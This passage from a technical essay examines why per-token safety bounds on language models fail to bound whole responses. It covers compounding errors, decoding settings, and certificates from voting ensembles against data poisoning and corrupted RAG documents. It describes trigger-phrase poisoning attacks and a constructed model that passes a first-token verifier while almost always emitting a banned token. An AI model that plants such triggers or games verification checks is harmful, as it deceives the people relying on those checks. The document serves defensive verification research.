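Later work by Foster and colleagues found conditions under which errors do not grow with length. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability and is also the standard loss for training language models. They assume that the class of policies contains the expert's policy, that the policies share parameters across steps, as transformers do, and that the total reward has a fixed limit regardless of length. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the proof uses the fact that the probability that the policy and the expert differ anywhere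 along a trajectory is the same whichever of them generates it. An error measured on the expert's trajectories therefore also applies to the policy's own.

Human text is closer to the output of an expert that acts at random. The result extends to such experts as long as the total reward is limited. Foster and colleagues prove that if every step earns its own reward, so that the total can grow with length, the number of demonstrations must grow with the square of the length in the worst case. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did not fall further behind the expert as tasks got longer. The results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

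For violations, the favourable case applies, because a violation counts only once. Suppose the training texts contain no violations and come from a distribution that the model class can represent exactly. The analysis then implies that the risk, averaged over prompts like those in training, is at most

2 · ln(N/δ) / n,

where N is the number of models in the class, n is the number of training sequences and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Length does not appear in this formula, but the other numbers are discouraging. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has ln N ≈ 1.1 × 10^10, so a target of one in a million would take about 2 × 10^16 training sequences. Even then, the guarantee would say nothing about any particular prompt.

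No real model class contains the exact distribution of human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that error can again grow with length when the class does not contain the true distribution. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences. If the best model in the class has an error of 10^-6, training on next-token prediction can produce a model whose error is larger by a factor on the order of the length, so about 0.01 at 10,000 tokens. They prove that no training objective that sums per-token losses can avoid such a factor in general. A different estimator can, but it is computationally impractical. Even for a simple class of linear models, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

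### Does correctness have to decay exponentially?

Rohatgi and colleagues cite LeCun's argument that an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n as an example of the view that the growth of error with length is a fundamental limitation. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide that includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called this a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself.

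Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error probability is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Without independence, the total risk is often lower. In the two-branch example, the average risk just after the first token is 5 × 10^-4. If every response carried that risk at each of the next 50 steps, the total would be 0.025. Concentrating the risk in 1 percent of the responses lowers the total to 0.0092, because most of those responses soon fail and the other 99 percent are nearly safe.

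In the key-token model of Arbuzov and colleagues, errors cluster because a mistake on a key token commits the model to a wrong course, which later tokens then follow fluently. The full formula for the probability of a correct answer is

(1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key is the error rate of the k key tokens and e_non, the rate for all others, approaches zero. What matters then is how fast k grows with n. With e_key = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the probability of a correct answer is about 0.37 if k is the square root of n, and 2 × 10^-44 if every token is a key token. If k stops growing at some point, so does the decay. No one has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so these are illustrations of what the model allows.

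For the third assumption, Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a response goes off track with probability 0.01 per token and returns with probability 0.1. As responses get longer, the share that are on track settles at 0.1/0.11, or about 91 percent. The probability of never having gone off track keeps falling as 0.99^n, and after 1,000 tokens it is about 4 in 100,000. The 91 percent figure applies if the requirement concerns the final answer to a mathematics problem, but if being off track even once is a violation, only about 4 in 100,000 responses of that length are acceptable. Miranda leaves the comparison with real systems to a future experiment.

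### Models that see their own errors

The formula also fails if one error makes the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

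Longer contexts alone could explain this decline, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the model's history with artificial ones, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically produce a new one. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Increasing model size mostly removed the effect of length over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

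The result was different for Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out intermediate reasoning before each answer. They were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text plausibly, or that earlier turns may have influenced them less because the setup deleted their reasoning from those turns. If the deletion explains the result, the benefit may not extend to errors within a single response, where the earlier reasoning stays in the context.

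The same paper measured how many of these arithmetic steps a model can do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, which would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps if its errors were independent. A one-in-a-million guarantee over 10,000 tokens requires a per-step bound of 10^-10, which is a million times lower.

Other studies found similar effects in different settings. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on long answers that a program can check piece by piece. When 15 percent of the earlier pieces were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. This could mean that hard problems produce many errors, so they also ran an intervention. The task was to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, A with T and C with G. The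 right answer for each letter does not depend on the answers for the others, so an earlier mistake gives a model no logical reason to get a later letter wrong. Still, when the researchers corrupted earlier letters in the answer and let the model regenerate a later one, it was right less often. Corrupting correct letters lowered accuracy more than correcting wrong letters raised it. Accuracy also fell with length, as a separate effect, but 95 percent of that decline had occurred by about 67 letters.

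How much errors accumulate depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same Qwen3 models and found that a counter, which the model writes down and increases by one each time, stays accurate where the running total fails.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Contextual Drag* that failed attempts in the context lowered performance on reasoning problems by 10 to 20 percent across 11 models and 8 tasks. New attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to the earlier ones. Neither telling the model about the error nor a successful check by the model itself removed the effect.

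*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models acting as agents that call software tools. When a failed call and its error message were in the context, the log-probability of writing the identical call again was higher by 17.38 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 35 million in probability. With greedy decoding, the models repeated the failed call token for token on 19 percent of the items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the increase came from having the call itself in the context, and the error message made little difference. A bound on a string's probability that was verified only for contexts without the string may therefore be far too low once the string has appeared, for instance because a user typed it.

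A model's accuracy in a clean context also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy after an error. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models the same problems with and without an earlier wrong answer in the context. The rank correlation between per-problem accuracy in the two conditions was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, too weak to distinguish from chance.

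All of these experiments measured mistakes in tasks rather than how often a model violated a safety requirement. They are good evidence that per-step error rates depend on what the model has already written, and that the dependence can be very strong, but they don't show how large the effect would be for a banned token.

### Errors a model can undo and violations it cannot

Some of the evidence favours LeCun's critics. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model corrected the error in 27 percent of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45 percent, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28 percent. A stricter, rule-based classification of the outputs raises the last figure to 43 percent, but even then most of the errors didn't lead to a wrong answer. Models do less well when asked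 to review a finished answer. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reviews without outside feedback don't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

Majumdar assumes such recoveries don't happen, but the analysis does let early errors raise the risk of later failure. Each error uses up part of the output's tolerance for error, so a later mistake that would have been acceptable on its own can exceed what remains. Majumdar adds up the probability of such mistakes over the whole output. If this sum, D, is large, the bound on the probability that an output of L tokens stays acceptable falls from exp(−εL) to exp(−εL − D).

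Majumdar expects earlier errors to raise the risk of later ones more in poetry than in code, because in poetry every token can depend on tokens far away. The formal results support this contrast only in part. The extra factor must shrink exponentially with length for poetry-like texts, but for code-like texts the proof shows only that it shrinks no faster than exponentially. The proof also assumes that the extra risk at each step is proportional to how strongly the current token depends on earlier wrong tokens, and the paper does not test this assumption on generated text.

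For a single forbidden event, there is no tolerance to use up, so D is zero. In the two-branch example, "Sure" and a refusal are both acceptable, yet the next step is five million times riskier after one than after the other. A measure of the errors made so far cannot detect this difference, because no errors have occurred yet.

Recovery can still reduce the risk of violating a safety property, but only if it happens before the violation. A chatbot that has written "Sure" can still refuse. Suppose that at every step of a compliant answer it produces the banned token with probability 0.05, as before, and switches to a refusal with probability 0.1. About a third of the compliant answers then end in a violation instead of 92 percent, and the total risk falls from 0.0092 to 0.0033. Even if the model always switched to a refusal after one more token, that token would be the banned one in 5 percent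 of cases. The total risk would then be 5 × 10^-4, about 1,000 times the figure we got by extending the prompt's bound.

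## Why does a bound over an input region say so little about the full response?

A verified bound over a region of prompts covers only the first token of the response. A model can therefore pass the strictest first-token check on any region and still violate the requirement almost every time.

### A model that passes the check and fails anyway

Let S be any region of prompts with n tokens, and let b be a banned token in a vocabulary of 50,000. The verifier has to prove that p(b | x) ≤ 10^-6 for every x in S. Suppose the network's output depends only on the position in the text. At position n, where it produces the first token of the response, it gives the harmless token "The" a logit of 14 and every other token a logit of 0. At all later positions, it gives b a logit of 30 and every other token a logit of 0.

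At the first step, the probability of b is 1 / (exp(14) + 49,999), or about 8 × 10^-7, so the bound holds. It holds for every input region because the logits don't depend on the prompt, and the verifier's logit intervals would have zero width. At the second step, the probability of b is about 1 − 5 × 10^-9. A response is therefore almost certain to contain b unless it ends immediately, which happens with probability 8 × 10^-7. The sequence-level risk is above 0.999999.

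The construction works for any first-token bound e above zero, since raising the logit for "The" makes the first-step probability of b as small as we like. If the prompts in S differ in length, then instead of reading the position, the network can check whether the context ends with the marker that chat systems place before a reply.

Knowing the entire first-token distribution doesn't help. Suppose the verifier has determined the exact probability q of every first token for every prompt in S. The chain rule multiplies q by the later conditional distributions, and any choice of those gives a valid distribution over responses. A model that never produces b after the first step has a risk of q(b). A model that always produces b at the second step, unless the response has already ended, has a risk of 1 − q(end), where q(end) is the probability of ending at once. A model that mixes the two behaviours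 can have any risk in between.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) uses as background a standard identity from information theory that shows the same thing. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For two distributions over pairs of tokens, it equals the divergence between the first-token distributions plus the average divergence between the second-token distributions. If two models agree exactly on the first token, the first term is zero, but the second can still have any size. If the first model produces b at the second step with probability 10^-9 and the second model always produces b there, the divergence of the second model from the first is about 30 bits.

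Limits on what a model can generate efficiently one token at a time don't rule out the counterexample, because it only has to produce the same token at every later step. For an example of such a limit, Arnon and colleagues cite an earlier observation that a model cannot efficiently produce a random large number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy.

Even if nobody would train a model like this, trained models can also be much safer at the first few tokens than later on. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes the safety training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older chat model from Meta, as concentrated on the first output tokens, and finds that the model cannot keep up a refusal at later positions. A verifier that checked only the first token would test such a model where it is safest. The two-branch example, with its risky compliant answers, showed how much risk can follow an acceptable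 opening.

The first token also often has little to do with whether a response is harmful. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) compares two cleaning instructions. The safe one starts with "You" and recommends bleach and water. The dangerous one recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, and it starts with "To", which no reasonable list of banned first tokens would include.

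### Which contexts would need a bound

To bound the full response, the verifier would also have to bound the later steps. Once the model samples a token, the context has n + 1 tokens and is no longer in S. For each possible first token, the verifier therefore needs a new region containing every prompt in S followed by that token.

The number of regions grows with each step:

| Tokens already sampled | Regions to verify |
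|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^14 |

Covering all four steps of a four-token response therefore takes more than 10^14 verification queries, which would run for about 4,000 years at a millisecond each. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, the length Ghitu and Wicker use as an example.

The verifier could merge many of these regions into one by replacing the sampled token with a box that contains the embeddings of all 50,000 tokens. A bound over the merged region is valid for each of the original ones, but it can't be lower than the highest risk among them. For the support bot, one almost complete email address among the merged contexts would raise the bound to at least 0.9. The box also contains many vectors that aren't token embeddings, and the bound has to hold for those too.

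### The specification we actually want

Let B be the bad set and d the highest acceptable risk. The requirement for whole responses is

for every x in S: sum over all y in B of p(y_1 | x) · p(y_2 | x, y_1) · ... · p(y_T | x, y_1, ..., y_(T−1)) ≤ d,

where T is the length of the response y. Wadhwa and colleagues compute bounds on a sum of this kind for one prompt at a time. Here it must not exceed d for any prompt in the region.

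The same x appears in every term, and a bound that ignores this can be too loose to be useful. Suppose S contains 1,000 rewordings of a prompt, and each gives a different bad response a probability of 0.001 and the other 999 bad responses almost none. The risk of a bad response is then about 0.001 for every rewording. If the verifier finds the worst case for each bad response separately and adds up the results, it gets 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. This bound is valid but vacuous, because the sum combines the risks from all 1,000 rewordings as if the user had sent them at once.

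A more direct approach is to unroll the generation process, which means joining T copies of the network into one large network and verifying it. Researchers first tried this on recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from step to step. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) explain that unrolling T steps makes the network T times as large, and that the worst-case computation for exact verification grows exponentially with network size. They considered unrolling suitable only for small networks and short sequences.

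"Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks Using Invariant Inference" proposes replacing the copies of the network, one per step, with an invariant, a statement about the memory that is true at the start and that every step preserves. In its toy example, a network receives a number between −3 and 3 at each of five steps and adds it to a memory that never falls below zero. The output cannot reach 16, because the memory is at most 3(t − 1) when step t begins, so the output at that step is at most 3t, which is 15 at the fifth step. The proof uses one copy of the network however many steps there are. For a language model, a comparable statement would have to cover every context the model can reach, and contexts get longer with each token.

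Unrolling also gives loose bounds. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, describe how approximation errors build up from one step to the next, so that the verifier fails to prove robustness for inputs on which the network is robust. Much of the error comes from neurons whose input may be either positive or negative. The verifier can handle a standard ReLU unit exactly by treating the two cases separately, but splitting every such neuron produces exponentially many cases.

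Lin and Hong therefore split only the neurons that seem to matter most, starting with those at early steps. In their example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and its strongest competitor at most 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting a single neuron at the first step changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so the proof succeeds.

Both papers study classifiers that read a given sequence. A language model also generates part of its own input, by sampling tokens at random. We could include this sampling in the unrolled network by treating the sampler's random numbers as extra inputs. For a given prompt, these numbers determine the response, so the risk is the share of possible draws that lead to a bad response. But a standard verifier proves that a property holds for every input in a region and doesn't measure the share of inputs for which the property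 fails. The output also jumps whenever a random number crosses the boundary between two tokens, which makes smooth approximations poor. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, existing network verifiers cannot handle random choice, unrolling and decoding rules together, even with the extensions for probabilistic networks.

### One bad response and a set of bad responses

The problem is much easier if there is only one bad response, y. If the verifier has bounded the probability of each token of y, given the earlier tokens, for every prompt in S, then the product of these bounds is an upper bound on the probability of y. The verifier needs only one region per token, and even weak bounds are useful. If y has 20 tokens and each has a probability of at most 0.5, the probability of y is at most 0.5^20, or just under one in a million. Some decoders bound the probability of a single response for every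 possible prompt.

Loose logit intervals weaken a bound on a whole response more than a bound on a single token, because their effects multiply across tokens. If each token in a 20-token response has a nominal probability of 0.5 and every logit is uncertain by plus or minus 1, the odds of each token can grow by a factor of 7.4. The upper bound on each token's probability then rises to 0.88, and the bound on the whole response rises from one in a million to 0.08.

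The larger difficulty is that a requirement usually forbids more than one response. Imagine a harmful instruction of 20 tokens in which every position can hold either of two synonyms, each with probability 0.5. The instruction has 2^20, or about a million, versions. The model is certain to produce one of them, although each has a probability of 2^-20, or less than one in a million. A bound on each version barely constrains the overall risk unless the verifier also limits the number of versions or bounds their total probability.

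Even a requirement about one exact string involves many responses, because different token sequences can produce the same text. The model's tokenizer produces the canonical tokenization of a string, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines all the others as non-canonical. If every substring of a 20-character email address were a token, the address could be split in 2^19, or 524,288, ways. Real vocabularies allow fewer, but according to *Broken Tokens?* (2025) the number still grows exponentially with the length of the text. A model can generate non-canonical versions because, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, a softmax gives every token sequence a probability above zero.

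In practice, most of these alternatives have very little probability. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that probabilistic reasoning over all tokenizations is computationally hard, but finds in experiments that the canonical one has nearly all of the string's probability. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ignoring the others changes the log-likelihood by at most 0.5 percent in most cases. For a string with a probability of one in a million, a change of that size makes the true probability up to 7 percent higher. For a long text with a natural log-likelihood of −1,000, a 0.5 percent change makes it about 150 times higher.

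These are measurements on ordinary text, so a proof can't rely on them. Chirkova and colleagues also find larger gaps for text with long, complex words, which email addresses may resemble. If a developer has trained a model to avoid the canonical tokens of an address, the other tokenizations may account for a larger share of the address's remaining probability. Still, for most requirements, paraphrases are probably a much bigger problem than tokenizations.

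### Regions that contain few real prompts

A region S in embedding space often does not contain the prompts that matter, although we have assumed so far that it does. Casadio and colleagues use the term embedding gap for the mismatch between such a region and the sentences it is supposed to represent. They measured it on two classification tasks, in which a small network has to recognise either questions such as "Are you a robot?" or medical questions. Each sentence is represented by a single vector with 30 coordinates.

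They put a cube around the vector of each training sentence and used a verifier called ERAN to try to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the cube. They also generated altered versions of the sentences, for example with typos, missing words or changed word order, and counted how many fell inside any of the cubes. They repeated both tests with their semantic subspaces, the boxes around altered versions of each sentence.

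| Region | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical questions: regions verified | Medical questions: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ±0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around altered sentences | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain very few altered sentences, only 10 of 11,209 for the medical questions. The larger cubes contain far more, but the verifier almost always fails on them. The boxes do better on the medical questions, where half pass. Part of the problem is the verifier's imprecision, since Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 61.57 percent of the medical boxes and 11.69 percent of the boxes for robot questions. The percentages of altered sentences inside the regions also count regions that failed verification,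 so the share with a guarantee may be lower.

A region can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and it returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the new question's vector lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that it gets the wrong answer.

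These networks are tiny, and they read one vector per sentence. Language models read one vector per token, which may widen the gap. All prompts in a ball around a sequence of token embeddings have the same number of tokens, so a rewording with one extra token is outside the ball, however large the ball is. If the ball is too small to reach the embedding of any other token, the original is the only prompt in it that a user could type, so no verifier is needed. Lists of word substitutions avoid the gap, but they cover only the listed changes.

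### Decoding settings that change the bound

A bound on the softmax output may no longer hold once the decoder changes the temperature or discards some of the tokens.

At temperature T, the probability of each token is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. For temperatures above 1, this gives a simple rule:

odds of b at temperature T ≤ (odds of b at temperature 1)^(1/T).

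The two sides are equal if a single competitor has all the remaining probability. At temperature 2, odds of one in a million can therefore become one in a thousand. If that happened at every step of a 1,000-token response, the bound on the total risk would rise from 0.001 to 0.63. The increase is much smaller with many evenly matched competitors, but a verifier that has only the bound on b must allow for the single-competitor case.

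Lower temperatures usually make rare tokens rarer, but not when the rare token is the most probable one. Suppose b has a probability of 0.001 and the other 49,999 tokens share the rest equally, so each has a probability of about 0.00002. At temperature 0.5, b's probability rises to 0.048, and greedy decoding always picks it. If the bound on b's probability is below 1/50,000, or 2 × 10^-5, b can't be the most probable token, because the most probable of 50,000 tokens has at least the average probability.

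Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If k = 50 and the distribution is nearly flat over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, rescaling raises the probability of each kept token from about 2 × 10^-5 to 0.02, a thousandfold increase. A tighter bound on token b prevents this. If b has a probability of at most 10^-6 and is kept, each discarded token is no more probable than b, so the discarded tokens have a total probability of at most about 0.05. Rescaling then raises the probability of b by a factor of at most about 1.05.

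Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, for example 0.9, and it can turn a small bound into an exact zero. The token b survives only if the tokens ranked above it total less than 0.9. Then b and the tokens below it share more than 0.1, and since none of them is more probable than b, b must have a probability above 0.1/50,000, or 2 × 10^-6, in a vocabulary of 50,000. If the verifier has proved a bound of 10^-6, the decoder always discards b at that step. Proving this for every reachable context would reduce the risk for the whole response to zero, but it would require checking the same impossibly large number of regions as before.

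Results from one decoding rule can therefore be misleading under another. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) analysed a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps and gives the correct sequence for every part in its test set. More than 9 percent of its probability still went to sequences that sampling can produce but greedy decoding never does. Their method works at any fixed temperature, because changing the temperature only changes the distribution at each step.

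### What a first-token bound does establish

The problems with later steps don't arise if the response is a single token. Suppose a moderation system shows a message to a language model and reads one token, "allow" or "block". For a harmful message, the bad set contains only "allow", so the first-step probability of that token is the whole sequence-level risk. A bound of 10^-6 over all listed rewordings of the message is then the guarantee the operator wants, provided the region contains the right messages and the decoder samples from the distribution the verifier analysed.

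For longer responses, the bound still limits the total probability of all responses that begin with b. This can be useful if a format requires certain actions to start with a particular token. For example, if an agent must write a special marker before calling a software tool, a bound on the marker's probability limits how likely the response is to open with a tool call, but not how likely a call is later in the response.

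Whether a multiple-choice question is a one-token task depends on the system. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the answer in the full text with the answer letter that had the highest first-token probability. For Llama2-7b-Chat, an older model, the two disagreed more than 60 percent of the time. Chat models often start with a phrase such as "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the first token may not contain the choice. The effect varies between models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that on a standard test of general knowledge, Gemma-7b scored 30.2 percent by its first token and 50.8 percent by its text, while Mistral-7b scored 53.2 and 53.6 percent.

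A developer can remove this ambiguity by allowing the model to output only the answer letters. But the decoder then rescales the probabilities of those letters, which can push a wrong letter above its bound. If "Sure" and similar openings have most of the probability and the letters together have only 0.001, a wrong letter with a probability of 10^-6 rises to 0.001 after rescaling. The verifier should therefore bound the differences between the logits of the permitted letters over the region. With two letters, this is an ordinary two-class problem, but guaranteeing that the wrong letter has a probability of at most one in a million requires a logit margin of 13.8.

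## Is greedy decoding easier to certify than sampling?

Greedy decoding gives each prompt one response, so the sequence-level risk of a prompt is either 0 or 1. If a verifier can prove that every prompt in a region leads to the same response, running the oracle on that response determines the risk for the whole region. Such a proof takes far fewer verification queries than a bound on the risk of sampled responses.

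### One winner at every step

Let y_1, ..., y_T be the greedy response to one prompt in the region S, where y_T is the end token. For each step t, the verifier tries to prove that y_t has the highest logit for every prompt in S when the tokens y_1, ..., y_(t−1) follow the prompt. If it succeeds at all T steps, greedy decoding produces this same response for every prompt in S.

The proof is by induction. The first check shows that all prompts in S produce y_1. Now suppose they have all produced y_1, ..., y_(t−1). Then check t applies to each of them, so they all produce y_t. The last check shows that they all stop at the same point.

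A response of 100 tokens therefore takes 100 verification queries. The regions don't multiply as they do under sampling, because the verifier has proved that the decoder never picks any other token. Each query is also easier, since any positive margin between the logits is enough. With a sound verifier, no small probabilities add up, so the conclusion is as certain after 10,000 tokens as after one.

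A longer response is harder to certify. If S is a ball, the verifier may prove a different radius at each step, and only the smallest applies to the whole response. For example, radii of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.004 at three steps give a certificate of radius 0.004 for all three tokens. Each extra token also gives the proof another chance to fail. If the verifier found a winner at each step with 99 percent probability, independently of the other steps, it would certify only about 13 percent of 200-token responses.

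When either of two tokens could have the highest probability at some step, the verifier can stop there and certify only the tokens before that step. It can also branch, following each token as a separate case. One such step gives two possible responses, and 20 such steps give up to about a million, all of which the oracle has to accept.

### Votes from models trained on separate data

Current network verifiers are too imprecise to carry out these checks on a full language model over a useful region. Ghitu and Wicker use a vote among many models instead of analysing the network. In their setting, the prompt stays fixed, and an adversary who knows everything about the training procedure may change up to k training examples, an attack called data poisoning. The certificate must hold for every data set within k changes of the original.

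The defence divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. At each step, all the models read the same context and vote for a token, and the token with the most votes joins the response. A changed example affects only the model trained on its shard, so k changes can alter at most k votes. In the worst case, each altered vote moves from the leading token to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. With V1 votes for the leader and V2 for the runner-up, the winner is therefore safe from k changes if

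V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1.

For instance, a vote of 14 to 4 is safe from 4 changes. With 20 models, only a unanimous vote is safe from 9 changes, and no vote is safe from 10.

This condition comes from Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence for classifiers. Applying it to each token separately is unsound, because each count assumes that the earlier tokens are fixed. Suppose the vote on the first token is safe from 1 change and the vote on the second is safe from 9. With 2 changes, an adversary may be able to replace the first token. The models then vote on the second token in a new context, where the original count no longer applies, so the second token may change too.

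Ghitu and Wicker's sequential certificate uses the smallest value over all the tokens, which is 1 in this example. With 1 change to the data set, the first token stays the same, so the vote on the second token is taken in the original context. This is the same induction as above, with data sets in place of prompts.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker call a response stable if no token in it can change. This is often stricter than necessary, since replacing "Hello" with "Hi" would violate it. They therefore also define validity, which holds if the adversary cannot make the models produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

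Their algorithm for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes how many votes an adversary would have to change to make the harmful token win. Suppose 20 models cast 10 votes for one token, 9 for a second, 1 for a third and none for the harmful one. The attack that needs the fewest changes always takes votes from the current leader. The first change brings the leader down to 9. The next six bring the top two tokens down to 6 each, and the harmful token then wins with 7. The adversary needs 7 changes to produce the harmful token, so the result is valid against up to 6. It is not stable against any, because a single change is enough to swap the first two tokens.

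For a harmful phrase, the models vote on each token given the prompt and the earlier part of the phrase, and the sequential certificate again takes the smallest value. For one exact phrase, the smallest value is more conservative than necessary. The largest value is also a valid bound, because the adversary has to make every token of the phrase win. Neither bound covers paraphrases.

Voting on every token is slow, because all the models must finish each step before any can start the next. In the phrase-level certificate, each model writes m tokens on its own, and the models vote on these phrases as if each were a single token. For validity, this cuts the computation by a factor of m. But the votes split among phrases with slightly different wording, so the margins tend to shrink as m grows. With five-token phrases, the guarantees were similar to those for single tokens, and stronger for later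 phrases, because the models often ended up writing the same standard refusal.

The multi-turn certificate covers many prompts together. The adversary can make only k changes in total, and a change that moves a vote on one prompt may not help on another. An optimisation program looks for the most damaging way to use these changes and gives a lower bound on how many responses remain safe, without identifying which ones.

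Ghitu and Wicker tested these certificates with 20 shards of human preference data, using batches of 100 prompts for the multi-turn version. The table shows the range over three base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. A horizon is the average number of tokens the certificate covers. To test validity, they used an unsafe response from the data set as the target and assumed that the model had already written the beginning of it.

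| Certificate | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability horizon, plain vote | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Stability horizon, run-off vote | 8.0–8.3 | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Stability horizon, multi-turn | 7.0–7.5 | 1.6–2.5 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Validity horizon, single prompt | 20.5–25.4 | 18.5–21.8 | 8.2–9.2 |
| Validity horizon, multi-turn | 25.6–26.6 | 24.3–25.0 | 21.2–22.9 |
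| First token valid, single prompt | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| First token valid, multi-turn | 100% | 100% | 93–99% |

The paper's main result, an 8-token stability horizon, holds for a single changed training example and depends on an extra run-off vote. At 9 changes, the horizon is about one token. The paper also reports validity above 90 percent at 9 changes, but that is a batch average for the first token. The single-prompt certificate is more relevant to an operator who cares about one particular prompt, and it covers the first token for only 26 to 55 percent of prompts.

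More shards allow stronger certificates but make responses slower. In a second experiment, 500 models, each trained on 100 examples, chose which of 150 software tools to call. For the median request, an adversary would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples, or 0.5 percent, to turn the call into a different valid one. The ensemble called the right tool in 67 percent of tests, so some of the protected calls may be wrong. Inference took 150 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model without the extra training. Running all 500 models in parallel could remove the delay but would need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made inference up to 5.9 times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54 percent and the median certificate to 163 examples.

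Voting can also help where no certificate applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the models mention a chosen company, person or topic. At that level, almost every shard probably contains poisoned examples. The attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9 percent, and voting reduced it to 5.7 percent.

### Votes from separate documents

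Voting can also protect against changes to the prompt. Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An adversary who controls one of the documents can write anything in it, so the region contains infinitely many prompts. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG and uses greedy decoding to make the analysis deterministic.

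One version of the defence, secure decoding, runs the model separately on each document, together with the question and the response so far. It adds up the resulting next-token distributions and compares the two highest totals. If the top token leads by more than a threshold η, the decoder chooses it. Otherwise, the decoder uses the token the model would choose without any documents, which a corrupted document cannot influence directly.

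To certify a response, Xiang and colleagues add up the distributions from the clean documents only and measure the gap between the top two tokens. A corrupted document adds a distribution whose probabilities sum to 1, so it can change this gap by at most 1. (A poisoned vote can change a gap by 2, because it also takes a vote away from the leader.) The guarantee for one corrupted document then depends on the threshold:

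| Threshold η | Leader always wins | Leader or no-document token | No-document token always wins | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gap above 1 | never | never | gap of 1 or less |
| 1 | gap above 2 | gap of 2 or less | never | exact tie |
| 4 | gap above 5 | gap above 3, up to 5 | gap of 3 or less | exact tie |

A threshold of 0 suits short answers, which depend on the documents at almost every token. With a threshold of 4, close votes no longer end the certificate, but the decoder uses the documents less often.

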